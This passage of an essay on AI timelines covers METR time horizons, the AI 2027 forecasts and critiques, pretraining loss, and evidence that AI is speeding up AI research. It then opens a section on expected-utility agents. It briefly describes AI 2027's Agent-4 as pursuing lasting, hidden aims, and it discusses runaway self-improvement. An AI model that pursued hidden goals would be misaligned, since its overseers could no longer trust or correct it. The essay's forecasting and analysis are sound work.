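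The original tasks came from three collections. One had 66 short computing tasks, another had longer software projects, and the last had research-engineering problems in machine learning. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives their range as one second to 16 hours. METR timed people with relevant expertise and ran each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It then fitted a curve relating a model's success rate to the human time. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the time a person needs, the curve amounts to:

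odds of success = (h / t)^b

The number b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and b is 1, its odds of success are 2 to 1 (67%) on a one-hour task and 4 to 1 (80%) on a half-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. That makes b about 0.8, so GPT-5's success falls off more gradually than in the example.

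METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. By January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours.

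Experts who followed these measurements closely have both overestimated and underestimated them. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, more than three times GPT-5's horizon. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months she thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

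To get from METR's measurements to a date for automated work, a forecaster needs three premises:

1. The horizon will keep growing at a rate we can estimate.
2. Success on METR's tasks tracks success at real work.
3. At some length of task, AI will be able to take over whole jobs.

### Constant and shrinking doubling times

Suppose the best model has a horizon of 10 hours. To reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, the horizon has to double four times. That takes 28 months if it doubles every seven months, and 16 months if it doubles every four.

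If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the first four take 7, 6.3, 5.7 and 5.1 months. That is about 24 months in total, only four months less than with a constant seven-month doubling time. The difference grows with each further doubling. The infinite series 7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … sums to 7 / (1 − 0.9), or 70 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months.

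| Months from now | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | 7 months at first, then 10% less each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 33 hours | 80 hours | 34 hours |
| 24 | 110 hours | 640 hours | 160 hours |
| 36 | 350 hours | 5,100 hours | 1,200 hours |
| 48 | 1,200 hours | 41,000 hours | 20,000 hours |
| 60 | 3,800 hours | 330,000 hours | 3.6 million hours |
| 70 | 10,000 hours | 1.9 million hours | Infinite |

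After a year, the horizon is 33 hours if the doubling time stays at seven months and 34 hours if it shrinks, a difference too small for any benchmark to detect. After four years, a model can do work that would take a person about seven months in the first case and ten years in the second. Forecasters call the second curve "superexponential", meaning that it grows faster than an exponential. They have to choose between the curves long before the data can show which is right.

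### The dispute over the AI 2027 timelines model

Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the main forecasters behind the *AI 2027* timelines model, gave each kind of curve a probability of about 40%. They were predicting the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. They started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite after 45 months.

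Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six weeks of work, and Lifland thought ten years. With a constant doubling time, the horizon reaches Jurkovic's threshold after 45 months and Lifland's after 73. If the doubling time shrinks, it reaches them after 29 and 37 months. An eightyfold disagreement about the difficulty of the job then matters by less than eight months. (These figures leave out the model's adjustments for cost and for AI's help with research.)

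In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. Titotal pointed out that the date at which the horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on where the horizon starts. Someone had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median date of 2035. Lifland and Jurkovic had also treated the 10% figure as certain, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

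Titotal found AI 2027's reasons for the curve weak. AI 2027 suggested that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be half as hard as going from one-hour to one-week tasks, because it needs fewer new skills. Titotal thought the opposite more likely for language models, which learn from examples, since there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. AI 2027 also cited the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it. Titotal thought this weakened the case for the curve, because if older models waited longer for release, progress between models took longer than the release dates suggest.

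A better argument for a superexponential curve is that an AI that could do everything people can do would succeed at tasks of any length, whereas a plain exponential gives a finite length at every date. If such an AI will ever exist, the curve must eventually rise faster than an exponential. The argument doesn't establish when this would happen, and it doesn't support the 10% figure.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors and accepted some of it, but he still disagreed about the method. He agreed to remove the argument about release delays, and a newer version of the model treated the 10% as uncertain. A commenter on tdo's post noted that the superexponential curve implied a four-hour horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2025. The best model METR had measured by then managed five hours at only 50% reliability, so the curve had predicted progress that was too fast. But the next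 Claude model then more than doubled the horizon.

Around the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project introduced a redesigned model that relates the time horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time, so slower compute growth also slows the forecast growth in the horizon. The model still needs a threshold horizon for automating coding and a curve for reaching it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that relying on time horizons has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear which horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one would be, and people disagree strongly about how far the curve should bend.

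They added two other methods, one using AI companies' revenue and one using coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026 and that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months. He guessed that full automation of coding would correspond to an uplift of about 20. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging, but the agreement is weaker evidence because the same people chose the inputs.

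### One-off gains and physical limits

Faster growth since 2024 could mean that progress is steadily accelerating, or that developers made a one-time switch to a better method. The research group Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures of capability. The best fit was two straight trends, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers had not focused their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of task.

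The blogger nostalgebraist takes this further in a running thread of short posts, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025, after which it took the lead. Each company sped up once, possibly from the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, so the pace of the best models has not quadrupled. If that is right, a forecaster should extend the new, steeper line but not expect it to keep getting steeper without a further reason, such as AI speeding up AI research.

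Part of the acceleration may also come from the way METR measures difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models passed through this range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so their time horizons may have grown quickly in those years partly because longer tasks were little harder.

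Growth in compute also has physical and financial limits, and it requires more training text. Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply that a developer should train on about 20 tokens for each weight, so ten times the compute requires about three times the text. At that ratio, a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, like the first one in *AI 2027*, needs about 58 trillion tokens, and one trained with 10²⁹ needs about 580 trillion. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. Running out would not necessarily stop progress, because developers can reuse text, generate more with AI or rely on reinforcement learning. But they would then be working outside the conditions in which researchers fitted the equation.

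Power and money may run short sooner. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and chips do 40% more work per watt each year. A company that needs one gigawatt today, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, will need 23 gigawatts in three years. At $50 billion a gigawatt, that is nearly $1.2 trillion of equipment. Investors might pay for it if revenue grew as fast. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year up to early 2026, but no company can keep that up for long. These limits matter mainly for forecasts that need another decade of growth in compute, and much less for those that reach AGI by 2028.

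### The 2026 jump in pretraining loss

Some researchers thought pretraining had already reached its limit. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that most AI methods merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a better predictor, and proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards.

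*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes 13 models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI tested on unseen code from its own codebase. METR fitted two straight lines to the losses, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

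In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the data as evidence against a plateau, which is clearly right for 2026. But the same data include a long flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and someone who extended that line in late 2025 would have completely missed the jump that followed. A scaling law alone doesn't explain the jump. With a fixed method, each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by less than the one before, so OpenAI must have increased its compute much faster, improved its methods, or both.

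In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a fairly ordinary explanation for the steep decline in loss. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply all of that research, along with computing power it had not been able to use. On this account, much of the decline is catching up. Averaged over the period since 2022, loss has fallen only about twice as fast as before, which may be a better guide to the next few years than seven times as fast.

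Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges its sample of unseen code is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if nobody corrected for the change, it could make the flat stretch look flatter than it was. The change could not have caused a break in 2026, two years later. Mowshowitz doubts that the jump is an artefact.

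The capability indices do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers suggested a possible reason in December. They hypothesize that models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens as they work, so a better predictor may gain less from a long attempt at a task. Whatever the reason, loss was nearly flat while ability rose quickly, and then loss fell steeply without a matching jump in ability. Loss is therefore good evidence that developers can still improve pretraining, but poor evidence of when AI will be able to do a particular job.

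### Test tasks and real work

METR's measure has become less precise as models have improved. Opus 4.6 could do so many of the tasks that the 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, which is 25 months of progress if the horizon doubles every seven months, or 15 months if it doubles every four. Cotra also notes that METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated how long they would take humans without timing anyone.

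The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move a forecast by five to eight months. The growth rate could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

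METR updated its tests in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an exercise in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so a benchmark of such tasks will tend to show AI at its best.

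Even in programming, passing an automatic check isn't always enough. METR's *Notes* describe a study of code changes that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems. The projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimated time horizons from OpenAI and Google figures on how well their models do employees' real tasks. He calculates that, at 80% reliability, the horizon on this work was 33 times shorter at OpenAI and 41 times shorter at Google than METR-style estimates for the same models. The OpenAI horizon was about 12 minutes. Naam did not have METR measurements for these models and converted their scores on another index, which adds uncertainty. Employees may also give AI some tasks that nobody could do.

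A constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecasts by about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months, but would not overturn them. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If that continued, METR's growth rate would be the wrong one to extend. But a few months of data from one company, set against seven years of METR's trend, should shift a forecast only modestly for now.

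### How long a task amounts to a job

Even a perfect measure of task length would not settle which length is enough. Jurkovic's threshold was six weeks and Lifland's was ten years, while Kokotajlo required an 80% horizon of three years for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that he cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he was then using, the change brings the date forward by about six months. The change may have been sensible, but it came from his judgement of one model, and he could not have derived it by extending the trend line.

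A job also differs from a long task. If an AI gets each step of a ten-step project right 80% of the time and never notices its mistakes, it will finish the project correctly about 11% of the time. If it can find and fix its mistakes, it may do far better. A programmer also has to work out what a customer wants, remember why a colleague made a decision last year and take over when a plan fails. Someone could break much of this into separate tasks for an AI, but that person would then be doing part of the job.

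However, a company can benefit from AI without completely replacing anyone. An AI with a one-day horizon could make a programmer several times faster long before it reached any of the forecasters' thresholds. This is one reason the AI Futures Project now prefers to measure uplift. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that by November 2026 the biggest single influence on the project's forecasts was METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was making progress.

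## AI that speeds up AI research: from a trend to an intelligence explosion

AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and monitor training runs. This research produces better algorithms, and models trained with them can do more research, which creates a feedback loop. In I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, each pass through the loop takes less time than the one before. But each pass can also take longer, and a growth model from economics gives the condition that determines which happens.

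### A growth model of the loop

Let S be the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work a company gets from a fixed stock of chips. Let E be the research effort that goes into improving it. In the model:

growth rate of S = k × E^λ × S^(−β)

The constant k only sets the units. λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the speed. The true value is probably lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some steps can't start until others finish. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers progress 29% more slowly each time S doubles.

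While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AIs do all of it, doubling S doubles the amount of research they can do on the same chips. E is then proportional to S, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of S = k × S^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Forecasters usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, and ask whether r is above 1. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of S takes six months.

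| Doubling of S | β = 0.5 (r = 2) | β = 1.5 (r = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.2 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 3 months | 12 months |
| Fourth | 2.1 months | 17 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 24 months |
| First ten together | 20 months | 37 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. The AI improves itself in both columns, so self-improvement alone doesn't imply an explosion.

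### Davidson's model and the AI 2027 takeoff supplement

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model places this loop within the whole economy. He defines takeoff as beginning when AI can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and ending when it can do all of them. As AI takes over more tasks, output rises and companies invest more in chips and research, which brings the remaining tasks within reach. Tasks that only people can do limit the gains from automating the others. The length of the takeoff depends mainly on how much more effective compute an AI needs for 100% of tasks than for 20%. Davidson's median estimate was about three years.

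*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, considers only improvements in software, with no increase in training compute. It estimates how long human researchers would need to complete each stage without AI, then divides that time by a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI's help.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Years for humans to reach the next milestone | Median date |
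|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 (with a 15% chance of 0) | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human at the whole research job, including choosing experiments, and does it 30 times as fast in 30 times as many copies. A superintelligent AI researcher is further above the best researcher in a company than that person is above the median researcher there. The 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

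The 19 years came from a guess about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that an AI as good as the median researcher would take 10 years of human research and a superhuman AI researcher another 5, so the total grows 1.5 times, from 10 years to 15. They put the next milestone twice as far away, so the total grows 1.5 times twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which adds 19. If the superhuman researcher took another 10 years instead of 5, the same method would add 60 years instead of 19.

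The forecast depends even more on the multipliers, because 95 years of human research takes only about two months when AI speeds it up several hundred times. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but that waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next would limit the overall speedup to about 5 times. They estimated this overall speedup by multiplying guesses about several separate gains, such as catching bugs before an experiment starts. The same method gave a speedup of 417 times for the superhuman AI researcher, which they thought was too high.

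They used surveys instead. Six AI safety researchers, polled informally, gave a median estimate that they would work at 60% of their present speed with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, whose work needs more compute. On that basis, people thinking 30 times as fast with the same chips would make progress only about seven times as fast. Allowing for extra copies, greater skill and less variety among the researchers raised the estimate to 26 times. A separate survey of five current and former company employees produced an estimate of 24 times, but the two estimates are not independent because both used the same guess about the value of greater skill.

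Kokotajlo and Lifland say they relied on intuition because there was too little evidence to extrapolate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, calls for outsiders to test takeoff models as critically as they would a climate model. In December 2025, the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, moved the group's forecast for the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it assumed smaller gains from AI before that point.

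### From a measured slowdown to eight times as much code

In early 2025, the best experiment on whether AI speeds up programmers found that it slowed them down. METR recruited experienced open-source developers, had them list tasks from their own projects, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

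METR (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for those ten and 4% less for the newcomers, though both confidence intervals included no change. METR regards these results as unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. The experiment therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR thinks the true gain was larger but cannot say by how much.

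The original result no longer reflects what AI tools can do, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates. In a later survey by METR (2026), engineers and researchers estimated that AI multiplied their speed by a median of 3 but the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. The gap may arise because people use AI to quickly do many things they would not otherwise have bothered to do.

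Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to avoid relying on self-reports by starting from the amount of code written. Anthropic had reported that its contributors added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under a standard economic model, this raises total output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, if coding used to take half a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else. The estimate hardly changes if coding and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other, but it falls to about 2 if AI makes the code 1.8 times as long as it needs to be and helps less with the most important code. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5.

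### Research tasks that OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI measured how often its agents complete the tasks researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's November figures, grouped by the estimated time a person would need for each task.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
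| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents completed these tasks without human help 79% of the time for monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time for writing the code that serves models to users.

These are real tasks from a leading laboratory, so they are closer to the loop than any benchmark. But researchers probably delegate the tasks they expect an agent to manage. As agents improve, researchers will give them harder tasks, which could make progress look slower than it is.

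OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. People still set priorities and judged results, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. Each researcher was also running more experiments, but OpenAI notes that its compute had grown as well.

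### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Finished tasks and lines of code are inputs to better models, so they don't show whether progress itself has sped up. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on staffing, compute and the performance of released and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its historical rate on well-defined tasks, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

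The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

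Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The 80% figure is harder to assess than the doubling. METR thinks other causes probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to keep information from competitors. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, although METR took no payment from Anthropic and Anthropic had no obvious reason to hide evidence of a slower pace.

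The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Earlier in 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

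### Why a 1.7-fold speed-up is a large claim

If progress runs at 1.9 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues use the same figure and calculate from it that reality is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of so large a speedup by November below 4%.

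It would be easy to read 1.7 as meaning that each employee does 1.7 times as much work, but overall progress also depends on chips. Suppose half of normal progress comes from training compute and half from better software. If AI doesn't affect the growth in training compute, software has to improve 2.4 times as fast to raise the total to 1.7:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7

Software research needs both labour and compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's rough formula, its speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI has not changed the amount of compute for experiments, labour has to be 2.4^(1/0.55), or about 4.9, times as productive for software research to go 2.4 times as fast.

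The reverse calculation gives a much smaller number. If staff are 1.7 times as productive, software research goes 1.34 times as fast (1.7^0.55), and overall progress only 1.17 times as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, applies similar reasoning to a full doubling of progress and gets a labour gain of 4 to 9 times. She raises this to perhaps 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. She compares a gain of 10 to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from having ten times as many staff, who would get in one another's way. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12, which is close to her figure, but self-reports like these misled METR's developers in 2025.

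### Whether labour can replace compute

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) points out that METR's findings bear on two separate forecasts. He now expects AI to be able to do all AI research much sooner. He changed his mind only moderately about whether progress will then keep accelerating on a fixed amount of compute, mainly because compute for experiments may still become the limit.

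Economists measure how far one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). At σ = 0, extra labour is useless without extra compute, like left shoes without right ones. At σ = 1, more labour always helps, though with diminishing returns, as in Greenblatt's formula. The next table uses Greenblatt's weights for labour and compute, holds compute fixed, and shows the resulting speed of software research.

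| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.0 times | 3.0 times | 3.5 times |
| 100 times | 2.2 times | 6.6 times | 13 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 times | 11 times | 45 times |
| Unlimited | 2.2 times | 24 times | No limit |

Many economists expect σ to be below 1, as they find it to be for labour and capital in much of the economy. At σ = 0.8, the multiplier of 25 in the *AI 2027* supplement is slightly too high to reach, and 250 is far too high. At σ = 1, a multiplier of 25 requires labour to be about 350 times as productive, and 2,000 requires about a million times.

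Direct measurement has not settled the value of σ. In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it using data on staff, wages and compute at four AI companies. In their basic analysis, σ was around 2.6, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily. When they allowed for the need to run experiments at the scale of the largest models, σ was close to zero. The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. The benefits of some algorithms may appear only in very large training runs, and extra thinking would not make those runs cheaper.

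Davidson answers the strongest version of the objection by arguing that extra labour has already sped up research about twofold without compute becoming a bottleneck. If software research at Anthropic really is running 2.4 times as fast, it has passed the ceiling for σ = 0.5. The evidence cannot yet distinguish σ = 0.8 from σ = 1, because the columns for those two values are still close at a tenfold gain in labour. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic's redactions include METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

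Davidson's reply also assumes that the acceleration came from labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Counting this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. METR's finding doesn't rebut this argument, because it concerns compute for training rather than for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, increasing both labour and compute for experiments 2.4-fold is enough for a 2.4-fold speed-up, so labour doesn't need to rise fivefold.

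This would weaken the case for an explosion that runs on software alone, because a company can copy an AI researcher in minutes but can't copy a data centre that quickly. The present acceleration would still be real, and AI would still be the reason the company wanted more chips. OpenAI's report contains a small sign that compute is already scarce. When the company restricted work on one class of model in August, researchers moved enough computing to other models within a week to make up about 85% of the fall.

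Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to get round the shortage by choosing better experiments that yield more information from the same chips. They believe the best possible AI would be at least 1,000 times better at this than top people. Their evidence came from eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. These friends estimated that a company staffed only by its best researchers would progress about six times as fast as one staffed by median researchers. They attributed a factor of 3.25 to better choices of experiments. This gives some reason to expect that AI could choose experiments better than the best humans, but it is very weak evidence for a factor of 1,000.

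### Whether ideas get harder to find fast enough

In almost every field that economists have studied, each further improvement takes more research than the last. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that maintaining the steady doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This doesn't rule out an explosion, because r also depends on how much those researchers achieved. Effort doubled about four times, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. The ratio, roughly 5, is an estimate of r, because in the growth model S eventually grows r times as fast as E when effort grows at a steady rate.

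The results for software are less clear. In 2024, Epoch AI's researchers estimated r for several kinds of software and got values both above and below 1, with wide uncertainty. For the chess program Stockfish, where they had some of the best data, r was a little below 1. They also warned that compute was growing quickly during past progress in AI, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger experiments.

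This warning changes the threshold for accelerating growth. If labour enters with an exponent of 0.55 and compute stays fixed, r has to be above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Kokotajlo and Lifland give Davidson's best guess for r as 2. Their own is higher, about 4 in one calculation. If a value of 2 came from years in which labour and compute grew together, it would be only slightly above this threshold. Ten doublings of S would then take 52 months, compared with 20 months in the first table and 60 months with no acceleration. So if r is near the threshold, self-improvement would be slow enough for people to follow for years, a possibility that Yudkowsky dismissed in his debate with Hanson.

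Capability data do not yet confirm that growth is accelerating in the way r above 1 implies. Epoch AI tried fitting a hyperbolic curve, the shape the model gives when r is above 1, but separate straight-line trends for reasoning models and earlier models fitted better. However, Epoch AI published this analysis in April 2026, before most of the period in which METR attributes the acceleration to AI.

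### Whether judgement automates as coding does

All of these calculations assume that AI eventually does the whole job. In the *AI 2027* supplement, a superhuman coder becomes a superhuman AI researcher mostly by learning to choose and interpret experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected this to be harder to automate than coding, because a computer can check whether code passes a test but nobody can quickly check whether a research idea was worth pursuing. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already have the skill and a 55% chance that developers could teach it by building new training tasks. They gave the remaining 30% to the possibility that teaching it would require a scientific advance, which they thought would take human researchers 2 to 15 years.

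In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up "engineering execution rather than research judgment", as Kwa reports. OpenAI's account from September is similar, and METR's staff found nothing useful in the evaluations that models designed for them in November. Lifland and colleagues, however, extend a trend in "research taste", their term for skill at choosing experiments, and get a superhuman AI researcher between July and September 2027. When they keep only the simulated histories that match METR's figure of 1.7, their full model gives February 2027. In the typical one of these histories, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026.

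The model estimates this level of taste from the overall pace of progress, which Davidson notes could also have come from better coding. A speed-up from faster coding alone will level off, because people's decisions and the wait for experiments would still take time even if coding took none. If AI's judgement is improving too, the gains can continue after coding has stopped taking any time.

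## The AI as an expected-utility maximiser

In *AI 2027*, the danger comes from Agent-4's lasting, hidden aims. An AI that could do all of a laboratory's research would speed up progress, but that alone would not make it dangerous. AI-safety writers had long expected an AI like Agent-4 because they thought of advanced AI as an expected-utility maximiser, an agent that always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value on one fixed scale.

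### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which agents fit this description. They considered choices between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome is a lottery with only one entry. The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out their four conditions, or axioms, in *there are no coherence theorems* (2023). In plain words, they are:

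1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
4. Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers a gamble between X and Z to a certain Y when X is likely enough, and prefers the certain Y when X is unlikely enough.

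An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

Suppose someone would rather go to Rome than Paris, and to Paris than stay at home. We can set the utility of Rome at 1 and home at 0, and offer them a choice between Paris for certain and a gamble between Rome and home. If they are indifferent when the chance of Rome is 70%, the utility of Paris is 0.7. We can predict that they will choose Paris over a coin toss between Rome and home, which has an expected utility of 0.5.

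The theorem doesn't limit what an agent can want. It also includes no claim that breaking the axioms harms an agent.

### The money pump

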